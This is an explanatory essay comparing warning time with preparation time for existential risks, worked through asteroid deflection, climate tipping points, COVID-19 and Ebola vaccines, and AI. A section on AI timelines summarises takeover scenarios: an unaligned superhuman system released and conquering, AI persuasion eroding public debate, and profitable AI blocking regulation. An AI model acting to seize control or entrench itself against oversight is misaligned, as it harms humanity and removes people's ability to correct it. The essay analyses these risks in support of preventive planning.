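# Warning Time and Preparation Time in Deciding When to Act on Existential Risk

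## What warning time and preparation time mean

An existential risk is a threat that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. People cannot learn from such a disaster and do better next time, so they have to act beforehand to prevent it, usually on incomplete evidence. They can start now, which takes resources, or wait until the danger is clearer. Whether waiting is safe depends on how the time between the warning and the point when it is too late to act compares with the time people need to prepare. This comparison applies to asteroids, pandemics and encryption as much as to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

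In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to colleagues who thought superhuman AI too far off to worry about. One of them, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, had likened the worry to fretting over "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell answered that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long people will take to prepare and implement a solution. If astronomers detected a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. A worldwide emergency project would begin immediately, because we cannot say in advance how much time the work needs.

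The claim that a far-off date is no reason by itself to wait is close to arithmetic. The claim that an unknown amount of work is a reason to start at once is stronger, and it depends on how likely the threat is and what resources an early start would take. Someone in Ng's position could accept the first claim and still deny that the threat exists. Russell answers that denial with a separate argument. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, he points out, whereas laboratories already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He suggests that a closer analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Probability and stakes therefore help determine whether to prepare at all, while warning time and preparation time help determine when to start.

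### The rule for waiting

Warning time runs from the first signal strong enough to justify action to the point of no return, which is the date after which action can no longer substantially reduce the risk. Recognition lag is the time between that signal and the decision to act on it. Preparation time runs from the decision until the system or society is robust, meaning able to meet the threat without catastrophic loss. With W for warning time, L for recognition lag and P for preparation time, waiting for the signal is safe only if

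L + P ≤ W

A society can satisfy the inequality and still fail, because its preparations may not work. The inequality only rules out plans that would be too late even if everything in them worked.

Russell's asteroid can serve as an example, with invented figures for everything except the year of impact. A small push takes years to change an asteroid's path enough, so suppose the point of no return for the push is 2059, ten years before the impact. Suppose too that governments argue over the data for four years before they decide to act, and that engineers then need 15 years to deliver the push. The latest safe decision is then in 2044, and the latest safe signal is in 2040.

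If astronomers spot the asteroid in 2035, the warning time is 24 years. Preparation takes 19, so the spacecraft can push the asteroid in 2054, five years before the deadline of 2059. If they spot it in 2045, the warning time is 14 years. Governments decide in 2049 and the spacecraft arrives in 2064, five years too late to prevent the impact in 2069. Anyone who had counted back 19 years from the impact, rather than from the deadline, would have wrongly thought that spotting the asteroid in 2050 was early enough.

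Each of these durations can be changed. Better telescopes would produce the signal earlier, and so would a lower threshold for what counts as a signal. Given the same observations, a government that acts on a 1% chance of impact has a longer warning time than one that waits for 50%, but it also responds to more false alarms. Agreeing beforehand on what will trigger a decision shortens recognition lag. Building and testing the spacecraft before anyone has found a threatening asteroid shortens preparation time by years.

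Fire engineers already make this kind of comparison when they design buildings. Purser (2003), in *ASET And RSET*, compares available safe escape time, which ends when smoke and toxic gases incapacitate the occupants, with the time the occupants need to get out. He objected that designers focused mostly on how long people take to walk to the exits, when the time people spend on other things before they start to move is often the larger part of the total. This delay resembles recognition lag, and it is as easy to leave out when planning for a country. Under an international technical report on evacuation, which iTeh Standards summarises in *Fire-safety engineering*, designers estimate recognition, response and movement times and then add a safety margin. A margin makes sense for the waiting rule too, since L, P and W are all estimates and an error in any of them can turn a narrow pass into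 a failure. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed much the same comparison as an inequality for replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it.

Climate science offers a case of counting back with real dates. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, in *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), calculated the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. If renewables gain 2% of all energy use each year, the answer is 2035. At 5% a year it is 2045. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century moves the 2035 date to 2042, and tolerating only a 5% risk of missing the target brings the deadline forward to 2022. (What they call the point of no return is the latest safe start, the equivalent of 2044 in the asteroid example.)

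For other threats too, faster work allows a later start, and the deadline depends heavily on how much risk people will accept. Here, a response two and a half times as fast allowed a start only ten years later. Reducing the accepted chance of failure from one in three to one in twenty makes the deadline 13 years earlier, and no climate model can settle which risk people will accept. Even the slower of the two rates was ambitious. Renewables had grown from almost nothing in the late 1990s to 3.6% of energy use in 2017, according to figures from one of the study's co-authors in the European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action*. That is roughly a fifth of a percentage point a year, about a tenth of the pace that the 2035 date assumes. A latest safe start date is only as reliable as the estimate of preparation time behind it, and planners tend to assume a pace that nobody has yet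 achieved.

### Why the count ends at the point of no return

In the asteroid example, the last useful push comes ten years before the impact. For other threats, the gap can be much longer, and the earlier date may pass without anyone noticing. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument about AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. People planning careers in AI safety tend to ask when machines might take control of the world. He thinks they should instead ask when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which could be years earlier.

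In one scenario, a developer has built a superhuman AI system that can pursue goals on its own, but still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, or make it reliably pursue what people intend. Other developers will soon have their own version, and they will release it because there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. Only another unaligned system would be strong enough to oppose the released one. Its conquest might take years, but nobody could prevent it after its release.

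In another example, many limited AI systems, none of them superhuman, have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. The systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any proposal to slow development or to keep AI out of positions of power. Safety advocates wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

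In the remaining example, AI is even less capable. It is good at persuasion and not much else, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the safety community might also fall apart or get worse at finding the truth.

In all of these examples, the chance to prevent the harm disappears before the harm occurs, so the count has to stop at the earlier date. But they aren't equally convincing as points of no return. A rival about to release a dangerous system creates a physical deadline. Political opposition can weaken, and lobbies that once looked immovable have lost, so the second and third examples are better evidence that action becomes much harder than that it becomes permanently impossible. Kokotajlo allows for something like this, saying that influence over the future might decline over several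 years and that the loss may already have begun. If so, there is no single date to count back from. Anyone applying the rule would have to choose one, such as the year by which half of the achievable reduction in risk has been lost, and say that they chose it.

Ice sheets are a clearer example because negotiation cannot change how they behave. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, cite models in which 1.5°C of warming could doom the Greenland ice sheet, and note that the world could reach that temperature as soon as 2030. The sea-level rise from lost ice sheets could take 10,000 years to unfold at 1.5°C. The last chance to prevent the loss may therefore come within a few years, while most of the damage may occur over the next few millennia. Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, describe this pattern as usual for several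 large parts of the climate system, where the window for prevention is probably very short even if the change itself takes decades or longer. Once a system has tipped, governments can no longer prevent that change and can only deal with its effects.

### Emergency as a product

Lenton and colleagues also proposed a formula that puts timing and risk into one number. They define the degree of emergency, E, as

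E = p × D × τ / T

where p is the probability of a bad outcome and D the damage it would do. Insurers multiply those two to get risk. The Greek letter τ (tau) is the reaction time to an alert, and T is the intervention time left to avoid the outcome; τ divided by T is what the formula's creators call urgency. At the moment of the first signal, τ is recognition lag plus preparation time and T is warning time, so urgency is the two sides of the waiting rule written as a fraction.

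They estimated that reaching net-zero emissions would take 30 years at best, and that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero. It had shrunk partly because knowledge had changed. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) introduced the idea of tipping points around 2001, it thought them likely only above 5°C of warming. In reports from 2018 and 2019, it warned that they could be crossed between 1 and 2°C. The estimated point of no return had drawn closer much faster than the passing years alone would explain, and a society that had planned around the older estimate would have had far less time than it believed.

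The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time for an emergency response*, published alongside the article, gives a milder version of the calculation. According to that analysis, an exit from fossil fuels was unlikely before 2050, and Earth would probably pass 1.5°C of warming by 2040. Counted from 2019, that gives a reaction time of 31 years, an intervention time of 21 years and a ratio of about 1.5. IGCC, an annual set of climate indicators, put the remaining carbon budget from the start of 2026 at 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about three years of emissions at current levels. With a reaction time of 30 years, that raises the ratio to about ten.

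The formula treats this ratio as a smooth multiplier, but the waiting rule has a threshold at 1. For example, a threat with a 10% probability, a damage of 100 in some unit and a reaction time of 30 years has an E of about 9.7 with 31 years left and about 10.3 with 29 years left. The score rises by only 7%, although an immediate start succeeds in the first case and no start can succeed in the second. With 60 years left, the same threat has an E of 5. So does a second threat with the same damage and reaction time, a quarter of the probability and 15 years left. The two would rank equally by score, even though people can still prevent the first by starting at any time in the next 30 years and are already 15 years too late to prevent the second.

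Lenton and colleagues note that if reaction time exceeds the time left, "we have lost control", but their formula does not include this threshold. As the time left, T, approaches zero, the score E grows without limit, so it is highest when prevention is least likely to work. That may be fine for a measure meant to attract attention, but it would be a poor guide to dividing up a budget.

A smooth measure has some merit because nobody knows T exactly. Suppose the time left could be anything from 20 to 60 years, with every length equally likely, and the reaction time is 30 years. The chance of being too late is then 25%, and it falls gradually as the reaction time gets shorter, reaching 12.5% at 25 years. On this reading, risk should be multiplied by the *probability* that the response comes too late, rather than by the ratio of the two times, which can exceed 1. In this example, cutting five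 years from the reaction time halves the expected loss, even though nobody knows the deadline. Uncertainty about the threshold is no reason to wait here, and Milkoreit and Willcock argue that it strengthens the case for acting early when the change would be severe and irreversible.

Lenton and colleagues point out that after the threshold is passed, people may still control how fast the damage accumulates, even if they can no longer prevent tipping. For example, the ice loss that might take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming could take less than 1,000 above 2°C. Recent climate reports follow this pattern. According to the University of Southampton's *‘New reality’ as world reaches first climate tipping point* (2025), the second Global Tipping Points Report, by 160 scientists, found in October 2025 that warm-water coral reefs were passing their tipping point. A year later the United Nations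 Environment Programme concluded that the world had lost its chance to hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In the programme's best remaining path, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), temperatures peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with roughly an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Every further five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to the peak.

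So each standard of "robust" has its own point of no return. It is already too late to keep warming from exceeding 1.5°C by more than a very small amount. A brief and modest overshoot is still possible, but returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, and the programme isn't sure that anyone can do that at such a scale. When damage builds up gradually, as it does here, how late a society is still matters, so the ratio stays informative above 1, unlike in cases where a single event decides the outcome, such as an asteroid impact.

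### When a slow response does not mean a growing danger

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution against applying the climate comparison directly to AI and concluding that the world must be losing control if developers change their systems faster than regulators can respond. They compare the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The interval may well be shorter, but that doesn't by itself show a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control.

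Suppose a company releases a stronger model every three months, and its safety team needs six months to test one and adjust the safeguards. The team is permanently behind, but this isn't necessarily dangerous. Existing restrictions may cover whatever the new model can do, for instance if it has no access to the systems where it could cause harm. The safeguards may also have started with a wide margin, of which each release uses only a little. Or the company can postpone a release until the tests are done. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the danger arises when consequential changes are repeatedly deployed before anyone can assess or constrain them. Comparing two time intervals can't show whether this is happening, because it depends on how particular companies behave.

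The caution fits the waiting rule well enough, because warning time ends at a point of no return, unlike the interval between model releases. A safety team can be late for every release without irreversible loss, or late for just one and fail to prevent a catastrophe. Applying the rule to AI requires identifying the event that would rule out further action and estimating how much time remains before it, which is harder than counting releases. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that the gap between capability and control has no agreed unit of measurement, so a claim that it is growing by some amount needs more support than it usually gets.

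### Timelines and takeoff speed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, which is too short for most institutions to respond. A slow takeoff lasts years or more, with large visible effects before the most dangerous systems exist.

A forecaster can combine any timeline with any takeoff speed. One might expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of one week, while another expects it in 2028 and a takeoff of ten years. Suppose governments will treat nothing short of human-level AI as a signal, and then need a year to decide and five years to prepare. Under the first forecast, they have decades until human-level AI but only a week of warning. Preparations must begin by 2055, before any signal governments would accept, so if they wait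 for one they will not be prepared in time.

The second forecaster's world has much less time left but might still pass the test. If the point of no return comes at the end of the takeoff, in 2038, warning time is ten years and the response needs six. The economist Robin Hanson has said that warning matters more than speed, and on these numbers only the nearer threat leaves time to wait. But the chance to act could disappear partway through a slow takeoff, as it does in Kokotajlo's example of profitable AI systems and hardening political opposition. If that happened in 2032, warning time would be four years, and governments that decided to act in 2029 would be ready in 2034, two years too late.

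## Asteroids and the value of early detection

Asteroid impacts are the simplest threat to apply the waiting rule to, because astronomers can predict one to the day, years ahead, and engineers have tested one defence in space. The relevant objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near Earth's orbit. Here, a society is robust to such an object if it can make it miss Earth or, when the object is small, evacuate the people at risk.

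The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) sets out four defences. Governments can evacuate or shelter people, or station a heavy spacecraft beside the asteroid so that the spacecraft's gravity slowly pulls it off course (a gravity tractor). They can also crash a spacecraft into the asteroid (a kinetic impact) or set off a nuclear explosion near its surface. The council counts warning from the decision to act until the predicted impact. This period excludes recognition lag and continues past the point of no return, so the table calls it "notice" rather than "warning time".

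| Defence | Size of object | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and shelter | Tens of metres, up to about 100 m | Days to weeks |
| Gravity tractor | Up to about 100 m | About 40 years |
| Kinetic impact | 100 m | 1 to 2 years, if launched within 6 months of discovery |
| Kinetic impact | 500 m | 10 years, with ten spacecraft launched in a crash programme |
| Kinetic impact | 750 m | 40 years, with about ten spacecraft |
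| Nuclear explosion | Over 500 m | Less than 10 years |
| Nuclear explosion | Over 1 km | Several decades |

These limits are rough and depend on the object's orbit and composition. The gravity tractor takes so long because its pull is tiny. On the council's schedule, engineers spend just under a decade building the spacecraft and flying it to the asteroid, the spacecraft pulls for another decade, and the asteroid then drifts for two more decades. With a few days' notice, evacuation is the only defence against an object of any size. It can save most of the people threatened by a 50-metre asteroid, but it would do little against one that could end civilisation. For an object 10 kilometres across found only a few years ahead, the council had no method it trusted.

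### Why an early push can be small

A push along an asteroid's direction of travel moves it to a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. The asteroid then reaches the crossing point with Earth's orbit a little later on every lap, and the delays add up. If the orbit is nearly circular, raising the speed by one part in a million lengthens each lap by three parts in a million. After a time t, a change in speed of Δv has therefore shifted the asteroid along its path by about

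s = 3 × Δv × t

The council treats a shift of 15,000 kilometres, slightly more than the width of the Earth, as a safe miss. Shifting an asteroid that far in ten years requires changing its speed by about 1.6 centimetres per second, which the council rounds to the order of 1 centimetre per second. If the asteroid has 30 years to drift, a change of 0.5 centimetres per second is enough. If it has only one year, the change must be 16 centimetres per second, although the formula is only approximate over so short a time.

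The required change in speed determines the total mass of spacecraft that must hit the asteroid. An asteroid 200 metres across and twice as dense as water has a mass of about 8.4 million tonnes. If spacecraft hit it at 10 kilometres per second and it simply absorbs their momentum, the spacecraft mass needed is the asteroid's mass times its change in speed, divided by the collision speed. That comes to 4.4 tonnes for a hit 30 years before the asteroid would hit Earth, 13 tonnes at ten years and 133 tonnes at one year. The council assumed that a rocket of its day could deliver about five tonnes to such a collision, so one launch would be enough at 30 years, three at ten years and 27 at one year.

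A late push can also break the asteroid apart. The council warns that deflecting an object discovered late may take nearly as much energy as shattering it, and that a few large fragments could do more damage than a single body. It declined to endorse deliberately breaking up an asteroid without more research.

### DART and the length of a real mission

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first trial of deflecting an asteroid by kinetic impact. Its target, Dimorphos, is a small moon of a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. Using a moon made the result easy to measure, because astronomers could use telescopes on Earth to time its roughly half-day orbit around Didymos and detect a change of minutes. The effect of the same push on an asteroid orbiting the Sun alone might take years to detect.

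The DART spacecraft, which was the size of a refrigerator, hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 22,000 kilometres per hour on 26 September 2022, according to the American Physical Society. The first measurements showed that the impact had shortened Dimorphos's orbit around the larger asteroid Didymos by 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. Later measurements refined the change to 33 minutes, give or take one. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes, according to *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023). Debris flying backwards from the crater caused much of the rest. NASA later reported that the collision had also very slightly changed the two asteroids' 770-day orbit around the Sun.

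That extra push would reduce the number of spacecraft in the calculation above, but planners cannot count on it. The council expected very porous asteroids to produce little debris, and so little extra push. Engineers cannot infer from a successful test on one asteroid what another is made of.

NASA moved DART into preliminary design in June 2017 and launched it in November 2021. It hit its target asteroid ten months later, five years and three months after entering preliminary design. This roughly matches the council's estimate that designing, building and launching a mission usually takes more than five years. An emergency programme might go faster, but engineers had studied the DART concept for years before 2017, and a real mission might need several spacecraft, or a scout to examine the asteroid first.

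Five to six years is therefore a reasonable estimate of preparation time without a spacecraft in hand. If one is already built, tested and in storage, the launch within six months that the council considered becomes plausible. The council's sample flights to asteroids took 220 to 360 days, so the total would be 13 to 18 months. Storage saves about four years but does not shorten the flight. For the nuclear option, the council thought that designing and testing the critical parts beforehand could make the wait between decision and launch up to 100 times shorter.

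Readiness matters most for comets from the outer solar system, since astronomers may discover them only shortly before they could hit Earth. In the council's two examples, a spacecraft would have to leave Earth 130 or 200 days before the impact. A five-year construction project would finish too late, however quickly governments agreed to it.

### Finding asteroids sooner

For most asteroids, governments can increase the warning time as well as reduce the preparation time. Suppose an asteroid is due to hit in 2060 and a mission takes five years. If astronomers find it in 2030, a spacecraft can reach it in 2035 and push it, leaving 25 years for it to drift off course. If they find it in 2050, the spacecraft arrives in 2055, and the push has to be five times as strong because the asteroid has only five years to drift. A telescope also adds warning time for every object it finds, including those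 that need a kind of spacecraft nobody has designed.

In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, according to the National Space Society. By 2025, astronomers had found a little under half of the roughly 25,000 that NASA estimates exist. They have found more than 90% of near-Earth objects over a kilometre across, whose impacts could threaten civilisation, so the undiscovered objects mostly endanger cities and regions rather than humanity's survival.

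Many of the undiscovered objects are hard to see from the ground because, according to NASA, some are as dark as charcoal and others are hidden in the Sun's glare. The agency is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for them in infrared light. Even dark asteroids glow at those wavelengths when sunlight warms them, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor* page. The telescope will operate 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where it can search parts of the sky closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can.

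NASA plans to launch the NEO Surveyor telescope no earlier than September 2027 and then spend five years finding at least two-thirds of the unknown objects over 140 metres. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives June 2028 as the latest launch date. Construction seems to be going well. The telescope's sunshade arrived ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*. If the catalogue is 45% complete when the survey starts, finding two-thirds of the rest would bring it to about 82% in late 2032 at the earliest, twelve years after the deadline for reaching 90%.

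Old photographs can add warning time too. In late 2004, the estimated chance that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, would hit Earth reached almost 3%. The alert ended within days because astronomers found the asteroid in archived images from three months earlier and ruled out that impact (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

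### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Two decades passed before another asteroid caused similar concern. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres almost immediately published a possible impact date of 22 December 2032. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) estimates that the asteroid is about 61 metres across. That is big enough to devastate a city but well below the size that NEO Surveyor is meant to catalogue.

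The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, using a protocol that had existed for more than a decade but had never been used, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Agreeing on the threshold beforehand kept that step short. But nobody had to decide whether to build anything, so the two days are weak evidence of how long recognition lag would be for a deflection mission.

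Moonlight then prevented observations for about a week. When they resumed, NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* put the chance of impact at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) reported that new data soon lowered it to 1.5%. Before the end of the month, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put it at 0.004%.

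When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, astronomers should expect its estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Early observations only show that it will pass somewhere within a long, thin region of space. If that region is a million kilometres long and includes the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, the chance of a hit is roughly 1.3%, assuming every position is equally likely. Better data might shrink the region to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the region shrinks enough to leave the Earth out, the chance falls to nearly zero. This happens in about 97 of every 100 cases where the estimated chance has reached 3%.

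The wait for certainty about 2024 YR4 was short, but it could easily have been much longer. The asteroid was moving away and fading, and by the time of the UN notification only larger telescopes could still provide useful measurements. Micheli and colleagues date the last sighting from the ground to 23 March 2025. Lea pointed out in *NASA massively lowers impact risk of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* that ground telescopes would not be able to see it again until 2028.

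Suppose astronomers had remained unsure whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows and a spacecraft collision speed of about 13.5 kilometres per second. By the formula above, deflecting the asteroid two years before it reached Earth would take roughly 1.4 tonnes of spacecraft, if the asteroid held together. If that date, December 2030, is the point of no return, the warning time is five years and eleven months from the day the probability passed 1%. A mission at DART's pace takes five years and three months, which leaves eight months for recognition lag, so governments would have had to decide by September 2025.

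If they had waited for the asteroid to return in 2028, a mission at that pace would have arrived in 2033 at the earliest, after the impact. With a spacecraft in storage and a preparation time of 18 months, they could have waited until June 2029, which would have given them time to see the asteroid again before committing to a launch.

Without a stored spacecraft, governments would have needed to start preparing while the most likely outcome was still a miss. They can limit the waste by cancelling if the threat passes. If engineers had begun design work on the day of the UN notification, they could have cancelled it within about a month. Launching is a more serious step because, as the council points out, a badly judged push could turn a near miss into a hit. Governments can therefore begin preparing at a much lower probability of impact than they would require for a launch.

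After the threat to Earth had passed, 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on the same date in 2032. Only the James Webb Space Telescope could still observe the asteroid, and it could not provide the data to settle the question until February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out a collision and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. If a 4% chance of hitting Earth had taken as long to resolve, it would have lasted five months past the September deadline. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) warns that small asteroids, which are far more common than large ones, quickly become too faint for ground telescopes, so the speed of a risk assessment can depend on getting time on a space telescope.

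### A threat that does not react

Only the estimate of the asteroid's path changed during the alarm. NASA stressed that its lunar update reflected better knowledge of where the asteroid would be, not a change in its path. Gravity almost entirely determines that path, and the equations are well understood. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes using a few images of an almost invisible object to predict its position nearly seven years ahead. The main scientific uncertainty is how an asteroid's material responds to being struck, which engineers can study on harmless asteroids.

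An asteroid also doesn't react to efforts to stop it. It doesn't speed up when a government starts building a spacecraft, or become harder to see when someone launches a better telescope. Planners can therefore estimate warning time and preparation time separately, and adding a year of warning or cutting a year from preparation gives them one more year to spare.

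## Vaccines and shorter preparation

Astronomers may know of a dangerous asteroid decades ahead, but a new infectious disease can give as little as a few weeks' warning. The first signal is usually a cluster of unexplained illness or the genome of an unfamiliar virus, and by then the disease may already have reached several countries. Nobody can develop, test and manufacture a vaccine from scratch in that time, so safety depends on how much of the work people have done beforehand. A society is robust to a new disease if it can protect most people before they catch it. A late vaccine still helps everyone the disease has not yet reached, so there is no single point of no return.

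### From genome to vaccine in 2020

Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 or 11 January 2020, depending on the time zone. The table counts from the 11th.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
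| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials | 198 |
| 2 December 2020 | The UK authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | The UK starts vaccinating the public | 332 |
| August 2021 | More than 2 billion people are fully vaccinated | About 575 |
| End of 2021 | More than 90 countries are still below 40% coverage | 720 |

Design took two days. Developers then overlapped testing stages that usually happen one after another. A vaccine normally goes through a small safety trial (Phase 1), a larger trial of doses and immune responses (Phase 2) and a trial on tens of thousands of people to see whether it prevents disease (Phase 3), often with long gaps for analysis and fundraising. Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases 2 and 3 into one trial, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Manufacturers also produced doses before anyone knew whether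 the vaccines worked, which saves months when a vaccine succeeds. This practice, called manufacturing at risk, wastes money if the vaccine fails, and in several cases manufacturers did it because governments had agreed to cover much of the loss.

The large trials could not go much faster. Volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart. Investigators then had to wait until enough volunteers caught COVID-19 to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups, and the US regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. More staff would not have shortened these waits, because they were part of the task's serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another. The UK's authorisation came 128 days after the large trials began, so this stage took more than a third of the total.

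Delivery took longer than development. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a trial to 8 December 2020. Eight months later, more than 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, were fully vaccinated, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its population by the end of 2021, but more than 90 countries missed that target, according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024).

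Much of the preparation had happened before 2020. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify mRNA, the genetic material in the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines, so that it provokes less inflammation. Researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus disease, had worked out which part of the virus a vaccine should teach the immune system to recognise. The University of Oxford had already tested a MERS vaccine in people using its ChAdOx1 platform, a standard design that developers can adapt to new viruses. The preparation time of 326 days therefore depended on earlier research, and it was partly luck that this research had covered the right family of viruses. With a less familiar virus, the same effort would probably have taken longer.

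### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development, set the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The G7 and G20 support this 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments. By day 100, the vaccine should be authorised for emergency use and ready for production at scale. The 100 days therefore exclude the time before anyone recognises the threat and the months of vaccination afterwards.

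Repeating the 2020 effort faster would not be enough, because the large trials alone took longer than 100 days. Regulators would need other evidence that a vaccine works. One candidate is a correlate of protection, an immune response that can be measured in a blood sample and reliably predicts who will avoid the disease. Researchers would have to establish it before the outbreak. According to CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, the goal also requires vaccine technology for each high-threat group of viruses, agreed plans for manufacturing and regulation, and teams ready to respond. Ideally, developers would start from a library of prototype vaccines and adapt the closest one to the new virus.

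In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". Its scorecard counts only three vaccine candidates that had moved to a later phase of trials since the previous edition. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. In August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. It had been among the top three funders for every disease that the secretariat tracks, so cuts by one government can lengthen preparation time for everyone. The secretariat also wants any alert to trigger actions and funding that governments have agreed beforehand. This would shorten recognition lag, much as the 1% threshold did for asteroid 2024 YR4.

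The Mission faced a real test four months after that report, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola on 15 May 2026. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine existed. The Mission's 100 days began on 18 May, after the WHO declared an international emergency, and ended on 25 August, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). Oxford and the Serum Institute of India adapted the ChAdOx1 platform and launched a Phase 1 trial on 13 July, 57 days after the emergency declaration, according to the University of Oxford (2026). The institute had already made about 620,000 doses, before trials had shown whether the vaccine worked, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*. On day 100, CEPI (2026) reported two candidates in Phase 1 trials,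 so the world missed the target.

The first volunteers in Congo received the Oxford vaccine on 30 November. By then the outbreak had infected more than 12,000 people and killed more than 6,000, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). A WHO official expects the first results in January 2027. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has already bought 1.5 million doses, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*.

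Design and early manufacture thus went quickly, but another 140 days passed between the launch of the Phase 1 trial and the first injection in Congo. Doses were in storage, so the delay probably came from testing, approvals and local conditions, where violence has made the outbreak hard to contain. More money for vaccine design would have done little to reduce these obstacles.

### What earlier vaccines would have changed

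Barnsley and colleagues estimated what a 100-day vaccine would have done for COVID-19. They fitted a transmission model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, and inferred how easily the virus would have spread in each place over time if nobody had been immune. They then simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published and 232 days earlier than in reality. In the simulation, each country's vaccination campaign proceeded as it later did in reality, and restrictions such as school closures stayed the same.

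In the simulation, earlier vaccines prevented a further 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95% credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million and high-income countries for only 1.33 million, because many poorer countries had vaccinated few people before the delta wave of 2021. If governments had used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, the vaccines would have prevented fewer deaths, 5.76 million, but each country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions. With restrictions unchanged, adding more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems would raise the total to 11.01 million.

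The main estimate depends on the generous assumption that a campaign starting in April would have had the same flow of doses as the real one in December 2020, when manufacturers had already spent most of a year expanding production. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot know how people would have behaved or how the virus would have evolved. CEPI helped fund this study of its own mission, though the researchers say they had full freedom over the design.

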